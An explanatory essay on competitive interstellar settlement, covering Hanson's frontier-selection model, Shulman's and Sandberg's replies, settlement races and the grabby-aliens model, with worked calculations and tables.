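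The government would also have to last. A reader of Overcoming Bias noted that even ancient Egypt lasted only 3,000 to 4,000 years. Another saw a contradiction in Hanson's views, because he thinks cultures decay without competition but expects a world government without rivals to stay stable for half a billion years. Hanson agreed that culture probably decays without competition, but said a stable government might appear only after civilisation had risen and fallen many times. In the earlier interview, he had named "rot", the tendency of large systems to become less adaptable, as a problem even for a world government.

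Repeated collapse would not necessarily end the ban, since people in a ruined economy cannot build starships. But every recovery would give somebody a chance to leave before the next strong government took over. If each cycle carried a 1 per cent chance of a successful departure, the chance that nobody had left would be 37 per cent after 100 cycles and about one in 23,000 after 1,000. For the ban to last, Hanson's stable government would have to appear fairly early in the series.

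The strongest argument that a ban could last is that technology may stop changing. Hanson argues that once innovation has run out, a government no longer needs to be flexible and needs only to keep its abilities and its control. Forethought suggests that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software might one day make an enforcing machine almost perfectly reliable. Such a machine could make a colony keep its promises to its sponsors for millions of years, or prevent anyone from founding one for just as long.

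## Expansion driven by competition rather than profit

If one group of settlers left and kept spreading, its descendants could fill the Galaxy without earning anyone at home a return. Hanson's "Burning the Cosmic Commons" works out how such settlers would behave after frontier selection, the process by which the fastest spreaders come to make up the edge of the wave of settlement.

### Seeds and oases

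Hanson treats space as a desert with scattered "oases", such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. A seed is therefore a self-replicating probe, though it may also carry passengers. Hanson finds it hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim to an empty oasis against ships travelling at a large fraction of lightspeed, so he assumes that whoever lands first keeps it. A seed has to commit to one target and is too weak to try another if that one is taken.

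At the very edge of the wave, where every oasis ahead is still empty, the number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to the next stop is

G = R/(C A)

- R is the stock of resources the colony has gathered by launch, after it has paid for its launch site. It grows with s, the number of years since the seed landed.
- C is the cost of building and launching one more seed. It rises with the seed's speed v and with its hardness h, which is its ability to survive the trip.
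- A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to arrive, on average. It rises with the distance x.

R/C is the number of seeds launched, and dividing that by A gives the number that arrive. Behind the edge, G must also be multiplied by Q, the chance that a seed's target is still empty when it arrives.

One generation lasts T = s + x/v years, a stay of s years plus a flight of distance x at speed v, so the wave advances at x/T. Let G be the average number of a colony's seeds that survive to found another colony. If G were greater than 1 at the edge, some colonies there could launch a little earlier, or aim a little farther, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new edge. This can continue until G falls to 1, so at a stable edge each colony founds one other on average.

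### A worked example

Suppose a new colony needs 50 years before it has the resources to launch one seed. The number it can launch then doubles every 5 years for the next 50 years, and every 20 years after that. Seeds fly at a tenth of lightspeed, and half of them fail every two light years. If a colony sends its seeds as far as it can while still expecting one to arrive, the speed of the expansion wave depends on how long the colony waits before launching.

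| Stay | Seeds launched | Distance of the jump | Flight | Speed of the wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 years | 32 | 10 light years | 100 years | 0.057c |
| 100 years | 1,024 | 20 light years | 200 years | 0.067c |
| 140 years | 4,096 | 24 light years | 240 years | 0.063c |
| 200 years | 32,768 | 30 light years | 300 years | 0.060c |

The best time to leave is after 100 years, when growth slows. At that point R/C and A are both 1,024 (2¹⁰), and G is 1.

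A safer policy would be to stay 100 years but aim at stars only 10 light years away. Then 32 seeds would arrive instead of one, and the lineage would multiply 32-fold in every generation for as long as it found empty stars. But it would expand at only 0.05c. After 300,000 years it would have travelled 15,000 light years, while the faster lineage would have travelled 20,000 and held the stars at 15,000 light years for 75,000 years.

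Faster ships help only up to a point. By the earlier figures for a fusion brake, a ship at 0.2c needs about ten times as much launch energy as one at 0.1c. If that made each seed cost ten times as much, the colony could launch only 102 seeds and jump only 13 light years, but the shorter flight time would still raise the wave's speed to 0.08c. At half lightspeed, one seed would cost more than the colony's whole stock after 100 years. These estimates leave out the extra damage that dust does at higher speeds.

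Tougher seeds are worth much more. If half the seeds failed every four light years instead of every two, the colony would need only 32 seeds, rather than 1,024, to cross 20 light years. It could therefore spend up to 32 times as much on each one. In Hanson's example, a trillion plain seeds are worth the same as a million that penetrate twice as far.

### Patience without profit

A landing at the edge leads, on average, to one landing at the edge in each later generation. Because that number does not grow, settlers who cared only about their lineage's place at the edge would have no reason to discount later landings. They would gain by giving up one landing now for two at the edge in 100,000 years. This is why Hanson finds infinite patience in settlers who keep up with the wave.

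If a delay leaves the lineage behind the wave, each year of delay reduces the value of a landing by about 7 per cent in the worked example. That is the colony's average growth rate over its stay.

This expansion requires no return to the founders, because each colony makes its seeds from its own star's resources. Frontier selection would even work against settlers who repaid a debt to their founders. If a lineage in the example sent a tenth of its output home at every stop, its jumps would shorten from 20 light years to 19.7 and its wave would slow by half a per cent. After 1,000 generations, it would be about 100 light years behind a lineage that had sent nothing.

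Most settlers eventually fall behind through bad luck. Each generation finds more of the stars ahead already occupied. According to Hanson, later generations therefore stay longer at each stop, launch more seeds and accept poorer oases, but there is a limit to how slowly they will let a colony grow before they leave. Slower waves with different preferences might follow and use what the first wave left. A second wave that started from the same place at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would reach less than half as much space.

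The process resembles a fishery open to all, where boats race for the fish and the cost of racing uses up much of the catch's value. Hanson compares it to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks standing. On a mailing list in 1998, Wei Dai objected that the pressure for speed should apply only at the borders between competing regions, so their interiors might stay almost untouched. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, doubted that they would stay so for long, but said that somebody would have to work out a model to find out.

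### What the argument needs

**Varied values.** Selection works only if colonists differ. Hanson writes in "The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier" that settlement would be slow if every colonist had the same standard personality, wanted slow settlement and stopped the neighbours from deviating. The differences must also last, because a lineage that changed its preferences at random at every stop could not stay fast for long.

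Colonies must be free to act on their preferences. Hanson thinks the crucial era for control begins when competitive settlement first becomes possible. While the home system is still growing or innovating quickly, later and better-equipped expeditions can overrun anyone who breaks the rules. That advantage fades once growth slows. A fleet travelling at 0.1c that left 1,000 years after the wave in the example would need 2,000 years and 200 light years to catch up. If its ships failed as often as the settlers' seeds, about 10³⁰ would have to leave for one to arrive.

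In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi lists three things that could stop competition from deciding humanity's future: a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. He points out that nobody chose farming for humanity. Farmers displaced foragers because they could feed more people on the same land, even though early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease. However, a defensive advantage would not prevent a race to settle space. Hanson assumes that a settled oasis can easily repel invaders, but his settlers still race to claim the empty ones because nobody is defending them.

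After 15 generations, or 300 light years, the lineage that sent a tenth of its output home would be only 1.5 light years behind, less than the usual distance between stars. Chance would hide a difference that small. Selection this weak takes hundreds of generations to separate faster lineages from slightly slower ones.

If ships keep improving, latecomers can overtake those at the frontier, and what worked for one generation may not work for the next. Hanson rules this out by assuming that technology is fixed and shared. He admits that people living far behind frontiers have competed well with frontier people in recent centuries, but he assumes that the economies of scale that made this possible would not exist between stars. Assadi thinks rapid technological change is part of the reason competition seems weak today, and that competitive pressure may return if progress stalls.

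Selection explains why a wave of expansion would continue but not why it would start, so the first settlers need some other reason to leave.

In the essay, Hanson estimates at least a 5 per cent chance that the package as a whole will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

### Life behind the edge

The essay describes that future without equations. A seed might be as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship. Colonists at the frontier would behave much alike, because those with slower methods would have fallen behind. They would accept great risks to any one seed, since those risks average out over a wide front, but would be warier of dangers that threatened a whole region at once. Near the edge of the galaxy, where oases are sparser, they would stay longer at each stop to save resources for the next crossing.

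Colonists who had fallen somewhat behind would prefer a chance of going much faster, even at the risk of going much slower, because a middling speed would never get them back to the front. Some might cooperate in long "threads", groups whose members kept outsiders away and avoided sending two seeds to the same star. Threads that did well would slowly take over more of the front.

The essay also considers colonists who leave the race and settle. Selection works against them only weakly. In the worked example, a colony that left a thousandth of its resources behind at every stop would fall about one light year behind over 20,000 light years. The resources left at a stop could grow until they filled the oasis, and their owners could keep invaders out indefinitely. So for a long time, a settled region's character would depend mostly on which passing colonists had chosen to leave people there,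 and why.

### Settlers who also want to live well

In a 2012 reply to Hanson, Carl Shulman developed a similar idea. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The "Locusts" care only about spreading as fast as possible, while the "Eudaimonians" want star systems full of rich and happy lives. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would spread almost exactly as fast, because they could put off living well until the race was over.

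The Eudaimonians' probes would need only a few extra instructions for what to do after settlement. Every probe already has to carry an enormous library of designs and star maps, so the additions might take up a billionth of its storage and slow it by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. In endless space even that gap would eventually be decisive, but the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearest few billion light years out of reach. Shulman also expects machines with error-correcting codes to mutate far less than living things, so selection would have little variation to act on.

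Hanson accepted that this could work for a group patient enough to compete as hard as everybody else first, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person who has it. Another critic doubted that anyone would fund probes meant to do good in distant galaxies. Shulman thought it would be easier to raise money for them than for Locusts, which few people would want to support.

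Shulman's reply is convincing about who would end up with the stars, provided the instructions stay fixed. But the race would still use just as many resources, because the Eudaimonians would have to race as hard as the Locusts until it ended. If the reply is right, fast expansion is also more likely, because a civilisation could spread at full speed without valuing speed for its own sake.

The 2013 paper *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* simulated a Milky Way in which each civilisation had a randomly chosen strategy. "Parasites", which stripped the places they settled, won in the long run only if ships exceeded a critical speed. Below it, "mutualists" did better, much as slow-breeding species do on remote islands. The critical speed was close to the fastest that spacecraft have already reached. According to the paper, it is hard to reach because of the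 energy needed per tonne, so mutualists probably dominate the Galaxy. That seems doubtful for any civilisation that can cross between stars within centuries, because its ships would far exceed the critical speed. A ship at a tenth of lightspeed would travel more than 1,700 times faster than Voyager 1.

### How much a race would burn

Sandberg questions whether there would be enough generations for selection to matter. In Hanson's model, each jump is short compared with the region settled, and the wave in the worked example would need 5,000 jumps to cross the Galaxy. In the plan by Armstrong and Sandberg, seeds fly directly to distant galaxies, where each copies itself and sends seeds to all the stars around it, so the seeds reach each star within a few generations.

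The main obstacle to long jumps is losses along the way, not energy. A 500-tonne payload with a fusion brake needs about 7 × 10²³ joules to fly at half lightspeed, so sending one to each of 200 billion stars would take about 12 years of the Sun's output. But if half the seeds failed every two light years, as in the worked example, a single jump of 1,000 light years would take about 10¹⁵⁰ seeds. Armstrong and Sandberg expected their tiny probes to need only about 31 launches per arrival, even between galaxies. The disagreement about selection is therefore largely about dust and reliability. Hanson assumes in his essay that no seed can make a fast and reliable voyage of a million light years, and nobody has the data to say who is right.

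Sandberg also concludes that even the fastest feasible expansion would use up only a small part of the matter it reached. Dust and radiation limit how fast a civilisation can expand, and the matter needed to reach that limit would come from a tiny volume compared with the space it could then settle.

People argued over this again in 2026, starting from *The strategy-stealing assumption*, a post about how humans might fare against an AI whose aims differ from theirs. It assumes that humans with similar resources could match any strategy such an AI could use to gain long-term influence. Wei Dai objected that this holds only if the rivals are dividing a prize of fixed size. If settling space is like Hanson's race, they use up part of the prize to claim it.

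His opponents replied that a civilisation could send a vast number of probes at nearly the highest useful speed with very little of its resources, so burning more would gain it almost nothing. Wei Dai answered that rivals could still send more ships to each target, including warships, and offered a small model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each spends an amount c of what it owns, and its share of the second galaxy equals its share of the total spending. Player A therefore ends up with

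0.5 − c_A + c_A/(c_A + c_B)

Each rival does best to spend a quarter of a galaxy, half of what it owns, and the two split the new galaxy equally. Each ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy, but would have had a whole one if they had agreed to share the new galaxy and spent nothing. With n equal rivals, the total wasted rises to (n − 1)/n of the prize, so ten would together spend nine tenths of a galaxy to win one.

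The result depends on the rule that every extra unit of spending wins a larger share. That would be true if ships fought over each star or many seeds raced to land first, but not if the first seed to arrive could hold a star with few resources and nobody could make it arrive sooner. Sandberg similarly argues that once both sides have reached the speed limit, each extra probe adds another chance of winning, and he thinks this is one of the few cases in which a race could use up any amount of resources.

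One participant once thought that Hanson was probably right about the waste, but later lowered the probability to about 30 per cent. He pointed out that Hanson's papers never estimate what fraction of the resources would be lost, so they are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth. For example, the starlight emitted during the race is a tiny part of what the stars will ever emit. He also thought that settlers could reach every star in the Galaxy in one or two hops, which would leave little room for selection, but he considered the question wide open.

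### Races between groups at home

Competition might also motivate the first launch, which frontier selection cannot do. Sandberg (2018) considers two groups of the same species that start from the same place at the same time and want the same stars. He assumes that nobody can take a claimed star, because an owner able to turn matter into energy could destroy everything there before an invader benefited.

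If both sides can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources wins everything, because it can send probes of the same mass to the same targets at higher speed. Sandberg's formula for ideal engines gives a speed of v = c√(1 − f²), where f is the mass of the fleet divided by the total mass available to the group. If the richer group has ten times the mass of the fleet it wants to send and its rival has two and a half times, their probes travel at 0.995c and 0.917c respectively. Over 1,000 light years, the richer group's probes arrive 86 years earlier.

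The poorer group could match its rival's speed by sending a quarter as many probes, and try to win a few valuable stars. If the richer group found out, it could concentrate its effort on those stars and still get there first. Secrecy and unpredictable choices therefore matter a great deal. Once both sides reach the highest speed their ships can survive, neither has any further advantage, and each may gamble on probes that will probably fail.

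Leaving first helps most with nearby stars. If the poorer group left 100 years earlier, it would be first to every star within about 1,160 light years, and its rival would be first to everything beyond. With a one-year lead, it would be first only to stars within about 12 light years. If ships are still improving, however, later ones may overtake those launched early, and Sandberg suggests that rational rivals might all wait until their technology is mature. The stronger group would then win, so the weaker one has a reason to leave early and in secret.

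A group can also lose by being slow to use what it has claimed. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) compares two strategies. One spreads at half lightspeed but takes 100 million years to make full use of what it reaches. The other spreads at a hundredth of lightspeed but has no such delay and is 100,000 times more common. As the universe fills up, the relative success of the two strategies changes by a factor of two. A long delay also makes the benefit of starting first fade sooner.

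A race also changes when a mission leaves. A sponsor without rivals can choose the most profitable date, but competing sponsors each try to leave first, which moves the date earlier until the mission barely covers its cost. Competition cannot make an unprofitable mission profitable, however. If the home economy doubled every year and no mission could pay, investors would have no reason to race. Only people who wanted the stars for other reasons, or feared what a rival would do with them, would still want to leave.

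Sandberg warns that a race could still lead to great waste later if it starts with bad rules or none, because settlers far apart cannot enforce agreements. He cites an argument that resources could be worth up to 10³⁰ times as much if used in the very distant future, when the universe is colder, than if used now. If so, conflicts that pushed settlers to use resources early would waste far more than the launches use.

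### Is expansion an imperative?

The economist Wim Naudé (2023) describes a "Galactic Colonization Imperative" in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, which examines the danger that an alien AI might pose to humanity. He expects any advanced civilisation we met to be an AI. He argues that a planet's finite resources will eventually stop economic growth, so civilisations will want to expand beyond it. He adds that natural selection may favour those that do, and that delay would prevent an enormous number of possible future lives.

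He also appeals to self-defence, quoting Miller and Felton. Even a peaceful species with no wish to expand should realise that an aggressive one might evolve elsewhere and could take over unsettled stars nearby. This motive doesn't depend on profit or any particular desire for growth, and a species could act on it by sending a few cheap probes.

These arguments are weaker than the word "imperative" suggests. Growth can be a reason to want more energy, but even settlement spreading at lightspeed cannot keep up with exponential growth for long. Selection favours expanding civilisations only after some have expanded. The moral argument motivates only those who accept it. Self-defence is a good reason to settle a neighbourhood, but it depends on somebody being likely to come. Naudé's other main argument is that a civilisation should hide from anyone who might. A wave of settlement would be hard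 to hide, and he cites a warning that humanity should avoid looking like a rapidly expanding species.

Naudé also uses Sandberg's result about races to suggest that civilisations will grow rich before they expand, since the one with more resources pre-empts the other. Sandberg proved this for two groups that leave the same place at the same time. But civilisations on different planets would probably start millions of years apart, so a small early one could settle a galaxy before a larger one had built its first ship.

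Naudé acknowledges that he may be projecting human motives onto minds that evolution did not shape as it did ours. Such minds might prefer to cooperate or to avoid each other. He also mentions Lampton's suggestion that a civilisation with good enough remote sensing and manufacturing would not need to travel, since it could learn about distant places and make whatever it wanted at home. These technologies could satisfy curiosity and replace trade, but they would not stop another civilisation from taking the stars.

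## How the grabby-aliens model works

Once settlers compete for empty stars, a wave of settlement can keep spreading even if it pays no one at home. Hanson and colleagues assume that a few civilisations start such waves, and they estimate how often this happens, how fast the waves travel and when we might meet one. They base these estimates on the history of life on Earth, the present age of the universe and the fact that we have seen no aliens.

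### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out a coincidence. Earth took about 4 billion years to produce an intelligent species, and the brightening Sun will make the planet unfit for complex life in perhaps less than another billion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give these figures in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. The ageing of a star and the evolution of life on its planets are unrelated, so we would expect one to take much longer than the other.

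Carter concluded that evolution usually needs far more time to produce intelligent life than a star provides, so nearly every planet runs out of time. If it usually needed far less, we should have appeared early in the Sun's life, and if it usually needed about the same, the match would be a coincidence. Observers exist only on the rare planets that succeed, which tend to do so late.

Evolution could be this slow if it had to pass through several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet's habitable life. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter describes such a step as "against the odds within the allowed time". Nobody knows which steps were hard. In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests the origin of life, multicellular life, consciousness and language as candidates.

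Suppose a step happens at random and takes a years on average. Its chance of happening within T years is 1 − e^(−T/a), which is almost exactly T/a when a is much longer than T. Now add another step, which takes b years on average and cannot begin until the first is complete. If the first happens after t years, T − t years remain for the other. Adding up over every possible t gives the chance of completing both:

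∫₀ᵀ (1/a) × (T − t)/b dt = T²/(2ab)

A planet's chance of completing n hard steps within its habitable time T grows as Tⁿ. If each step takes 100 billion years on average and the planet stays habitable for 5 billion years, the chance is 5 per cent for one step, 0.125 per cent for two and about one in 46 billion for six. Doubling the habitable time multiplies the six-step chance by 64, however hard the steps are.

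We can use the same reasoning to estimate when the steps happen on the lucky planets. Every set of dates that is in the right order and fits into the available time is about equally likely, like n marks placed at random along a ruler. The marks divide the ruler into n + 1 gaps with the same average length, T/(n + 1), including the gap between the last step and the end. On a lucky planet, a step that would usually take 100 trillion years therefore takes no longer, on average, than one that would usually take 100 billion.

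Since 1953, researchers have used the same mathematics to model cancer. A human cancer typically needs six or seven mutations in one cell, and each would usually take much longer than a lifetime. But about 40 per cent of people develop cancer, because a body has some 3 × 10¹³ cells in which it can start. Cancer's timing also follows the power law. This is good evidence that the mathematics works, but it is not evidence for or against hard steps in evolution.

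Other kinds of step fit into the same formula. Easy steps and fixed delays shorten the time available for the hard ones. A step that a planet can attempt only once changes the odds by a constant factor. Some steps, such as those Hanson discusses in *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps*, count more than once. If a species needs the right eye, hand and stomach at once, and the number of available versions of each grows steadily, that one step adds three to n, so n need not equal the number of events in the fossil record.

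### How many steps Earth took

Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps, e, from the gaps before, between and after them. They estimate that Earth can support life for about 5.4 billion years in total, so the average gap is 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. About 1.1 billion years remain before Earth becomes uninhabitable for complex life, and a gap of that length implies 3.9 steps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after the planet became habitable, which implies 12.5 steps. The start of life is hard to date, however, and a gap of 0.2 billion years would imply 26 steps, while a gap of 0.8 billion years would imply 5.7.

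Hanson and his coauthors settle on a power of 6 as a cautious middle value and treat 3 to 12 as plausible, since two random gaps are too few for a precise estimate. Long delays on Earth would lower the power. Hard steps that happened elsewhere before life travelled here, or that are still ahead of us, would raise it. The model also needs a power for a region the size of a galaxy, where stars form at different dates, and this is usually higher than the power for one planet.

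In 2021, Hanson and colleagues knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps had occurred. Mills and colleagues have since challenged the hard-steps model's assumptions in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), using evidence of how life and Earth's surface have changed together. They argue that the origin of humans, or something like them, was more predictable than Carter thought. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* describes a view of this kind, in which no step was unlikely and complex life came late because the planet took so long to become suitable for it.

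In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson replies that the major transitions seem to be spread roughly evenly through Earth's history, and that the usual gap between them is about as long as the time Earth has left. He considers this a remarkable coincidence unless there were hard steps. The reply has some force, because if a planet simply needed 4 billion years for its conditions to become right, there would be no reason for that to happen near the end of its habitable life. But the evidence is a few uncertain dates from one planet.

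Much of the model depends on the value of n. If every suitable planet produced intelligent life after a similar delay, n would be close to zero, and long-lived planets would be little more likely than ours to produce it. The date of humanity's appearance would then need much less explanation, but it would be harder to explain why we see no sign of aliens.

### Why humanity looks early

About 95 per cent of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of 2,000. If intelligent life requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another has a million times the chance of producing it, provided that chance is still small. Most intelligent life should therefore appear on long-lived planets in the distant future.

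Aaronson finds the timing of our arrival odd because, compared with the Sun's lifetime, it looks like a lucky draw from a random process that nearly ran out of time, but it looks "crazily, freakishly early" compared with the lifetimes of all stars.

To put a number on this, Hanson and colleagues calculate the rate at which advanced life appears at date t:

α(t) ∝ ∫ ϱ(b) × (t − b)ⁿ⁻¹ × (H(L) − H(t − b)) db

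Here ϱ(b) is the rate at which suitable stars form at date b. The next factor applies the hard-steps rule to a planet of age t − b. Its power is n − 1 because α is a rate, not a running total. H gives the share of planets with lifetimes up to a given length, and L is the longest lifetime allowed, so the last factor is the share of planets still habitable at that age.

Overall star formation peaked about 4 billion years after the Big Bang, but supernovae and other explosions would have sterilised many early planets. The calculation therefore assumes that the formation of suitable stars peaks at 12 billion years. The next table gives the share of all advanced life that would appear before today, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, if nothing interfered with latecomers.

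| Power n | Longest habitable lifetime of a planet | Share appearing before today |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 billion years | under 10.6% |
| 3 | 15 billion years | under 10% |
| 2 | 20 billion years | under 8.4%, or under 12.4% if heavier stars are much more suitable |
| above 1.5 | over 1 trillion years | under 1% |

In the first three rows, humanity's early arrival is a fairly mild surprise, since one civilisation in ten has to be among the earliest tenth. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that more than 99 per cent of advanced life appears after today unless n is below 3 and planets last less than 50 billion years. The first row does not support that, because humanity can be at around the tenth percentile with six steps and short-lived planets. Humanity looks extremely early only if planets of small, long-lived stars can also produce advanced life.

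Planets around small stars may be poor places for life. They orbit close to their stars, so many would keep one side permanently facing the light, and flares could strip away their air. Hanson and colleagues answer that small stars would have to be almost completely unsuitable to cancel the advantage of their planets' long lifetimes. If the chance of advanced life grows with the sixth power of a planet's lifetime, a planet that lasts 100 times as long has up to 10¹² times the chance. They also point out that many of these problems hardly matter on ocean worlds, which make up a large share of planets. That is a good reason not to rule out small stars, but nobody has found life on any planet except Earth.

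### The deadline

The calculation assumes that one civilisation's appearance does not affect the chance of others appearing. Grabby civilisations break this assumption, because nobody else can arise in the space they hold. If they fill the universe fairly soon, no new civilisations can arise during most of the trillions of years that small stars last.

If grabby civilisations filled all of space at the same moment, D years after the Big Bang, half of all civilisations would arise after D × (1/2)^(1/n), where n is the power. For n = 6, that is 0.89D. If D were 15.5 billion years, the middle civilisation would appear at 13.8 billion, which is our own date. The power that made us look early also concentrates civilisations' origin dates just before the deadline. In the full model, space fills up gradually, and at different dates in different places.

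This explanation works for any kind of life, since a newcomer on an ocean world faces the same deadline as one on dry land. But it takes for granted that we are outside the expanding civilisations. Aaronson points out that this is strange if those civilisations will hold trillions of times more conscious experiences than everyone outside them. According to Aaronson, Hanson treats it as a brute fact and explains the rest from there. Someone who thinks we should expect to be typical of all conscious beings, and not just of civilisations that look out on an empty universe, will find the deadline a much less satisfying explanation.

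### Three numbers and where they come from

In the model, each galaxy-sized region has the same small chance, (t/k)ⁿ, of producing a grabby civilisation by date t, unless a settlement wave has already reached it. Each grabby civilisation expands in every direction at speed s until it meets another. The space it takes stays under grabby control for ever and looks different from untouched space. The model ignores galaxy clustering at scales below about 100 million light years, and it does not need to specify what happens when two civilisations meet. Quiet civilisations may be far more common than grabby ones, but they do not affect the pattern of settlement.

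Three numbers therefore determine everything: n, k and s. Earth's history supplies n, as described above.

The constant k sets how often grabby civilisations arise. A larger k makes them start later and farther apart, but it multiplies every time and distance by the same factor, so the pattern stays the same. One date is therefore enough to estimate k, and Hanson and colleagues use today's. They reason that if we have some chance of becoming grabby within about 10 million years, today is close to a possible starting date for a grabby civilisation. They treat it as a random draw from all such dates, equally likely to fall anywhere in the order from earliest to latest.

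We can use our date this way even if we never become grabby, as long as we have a real chance of doing so and our timing is no more unusual than anyone else's. Hanson and his co-authors compare this to standing on an unfamiliar planet and judging from how things move that you could jump 1.3 metres, when you can manage only half a metre on Earth. You can conclude that gravity there is about as strong as on Mars, even if you never jump. Because grabby civilisations start so close together before the deadline, our date determines their rate to within about a factor of two for powers of 3 or more.

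### Why an empty sky points to fast aliens

The estimate of expansion speed comes from the absence of alien volumes in our sky. If a grabby civilisation starts 3 billion light years away, its first light reaches us after 3 billion years, ignoring the expansion of the universe. If its settlers travel at half lightspeed, they arrive after 6 billion years, so we could watch them coming for 3 billion years. At 0.9c, they arrive only 333 million years after the first light.

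Fast settlers are visible for only a short interval before they arrive, so a random observer is unlikely to live during it. Earlier observers see no settlers, and an observer selection effect rules out later observers like us because settlers already hold the planet.

The physicist S. Jay Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, worked out the odds. Let N be the average number of expanding civilisations that would have started close enough, and early enough, for their light to have reached a given point by now. Settlers travelling at a fraction v of lightspeed cover v³ of the volume that light covers, so on average Nv³ of these civilisations would already have arrived, and N(1 − v³) would be visible on their way. If h is the share of the universe that settlers have filled, the chance that none has arrived is

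1 − h = e^(−Nv³)

and the chance of seeing none on the way is

e^(−N(1 − v³)) = (1 − h)^(1/v³ − 1)

The next table applies this to a universe that is half full.

| Speed of the wave | Warning from 3 billion light years away | Chance that an observer sees at least one wave |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 27 billion years | almost 100% |
| 0.5c | 3 billion years | 99% |
| 0.8c | 750 million years | 48% |
| 0.9c | 333 million years | 23% |
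| 0.99c | 30 million years | 2% |

At an expansion speed of about 0.79c, a civilisation has an even chance of seeing no others. Hanson and colleagues reach a similar result with their own simulations, in which a typical civilisation will probably see no others if they expand faster than about 75 per cent of lightspeed. Speeds below about a third of lightspeed fit the empty sky very badly, especially if n is large. In a preprint of the same work, *A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) conclude that aliens expand at over half of lightspeed.

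This estimate applies only if grabby aliens exist in the numbers the model implies and visibly change the space they hold. An empty sky alone doesn't show that fast aliens exist, because the sky would also look empty if nobody had ever expanded. The reason to believe in grabby aliens is that humanity seems to have appeared early in the universe's history. If they do exist, the empty sky rules out slow ones, because we would see them.

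In the worked example of frontier selection, the best settlement wave moved at only 0.08c. If such waves had filled even 1 per cent of the universe, the chance that we would see an empty sky would be about one in 330 million. So either almost nobody expands at that speed, or we would not recognise the results if we saw them.

### The simulation

Hanson and colleagues use coordinates that expand with the universe, so galaxies keep roughly the same positions in the model. They also rescale time so that a wave of constant speed covers equal coordinate distances in equal times. A settlement wave keeps its speed relative to nearby galaxies because it repeatedly stops to gather resources and sets off again.

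On the new timescale, a power of 6 becomes a power of 18 if the universe's size grows with time to the power 2/3, as it did when matter dominated its expansion. Growth to the power 0.9 fits the whole period from the Big Bang to 20 billion years better, but would make the effective power about three times as high. Hanson and his coauthors use 2/3 because it gives less extreme results.

Each run starts with a box of space and 100 million candidate civilisations. The computer gives each candidate a random position and a random starting date, with later dates more likely according to the power law. It then goes through the candidates from earliest to latest and removes any whose position an earlier civilisation's wave has already reached. The remaining candidates are the grabby civilisations. To avoid artificial edges, a wave that leaves one side of the box re-enters on the opposite side.

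To turn a run into real dates, Hanson and his coauthors randomly pick one of the surviving civilisations that see no others when they start, let it represent humanity, and set its starting date to 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. Changing the expansion speed changes only the distances, and changing k rescales times and distances together, so new runs are needed only when n changes. Most results are averages of five runs.

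### What it predicts

Hanson and his co-authors estimate that grabby civilisations now hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. Each will eventually hold between 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁷ galaxies, if civilisations that meet keep what they have. Our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

The galaxy counts include many small galaxies. The average one has about 10⁸ stars, roughly a thousandth of the Milky Way's 10¹¹, so the range is equivalent to between 100 and 30,000 Milky Ways. At the paper's figure of 7 × 10⁷ galaxies in a cube one gigaparsec (3.26 billion light years) wide, a civilisation would end up with a region between about 230 million and 1.5 billion light years in radius. Halving the expansion speed would leave each civilisation with an eighth as many galaxies.

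The meeting time assumes that our descendants also expand, so the two civilisations move towards each other. If we stayed at home, the other civilisation would take about twice as long to reach us, on the simulation's timescale.

The authors publish detailed figures for a power of 6 and waves travelling at half lightspeed. The columns give the values below which 1, 25 and 75 per cent of grabby civilisations fall. Each row has its own ranking, so a column does not describe a single civilisation.

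| For a grabby civilisation | 1% | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date, after the Big Bang | 9.0 billion years | 15.3 billion years | 21.2 billion years |
| Time until it meets another | 19 million years | 488 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| Time until it sees another | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Width of the largest alien volume in its sky | 0 | 7.6° | 52° |
| Share of the universe still empty when it starts | 1% | 32% | 83% |

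(The paper gives the widths as 0.132 and 0.908 without a unit. The table treats them as radians, which fits the authors' description of volumes much larger than the full Moon.)

If civilisations expand at half lightspeed, more than three quarters of them can see another when they start, and the volume they see usually looks at least 15 times as wide as the Moon. We see none, so we would be in the minority. We would also be early, because our date of 13.8 billion years falls in the earliest quarter of start dates. The two are linked because early civilisations have fewer neighbours to see. Half lightspeed is therefore possible but fits our situation poorly.

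In the other detailed scenario, waves travel at 0.75c and the power is 12. At least a quarter of civilisations start with an empty sky, and just over a quarter start before our date. Three quarters of civilisations meet a neighbour within about 880 million years. Higher powers bring civilisations closer together in time and space, so each gets less territory and meets a neighbour sooner. In every scenario, the earliest starters tend to end up with the most space, while late ones fill the remaining gaps.

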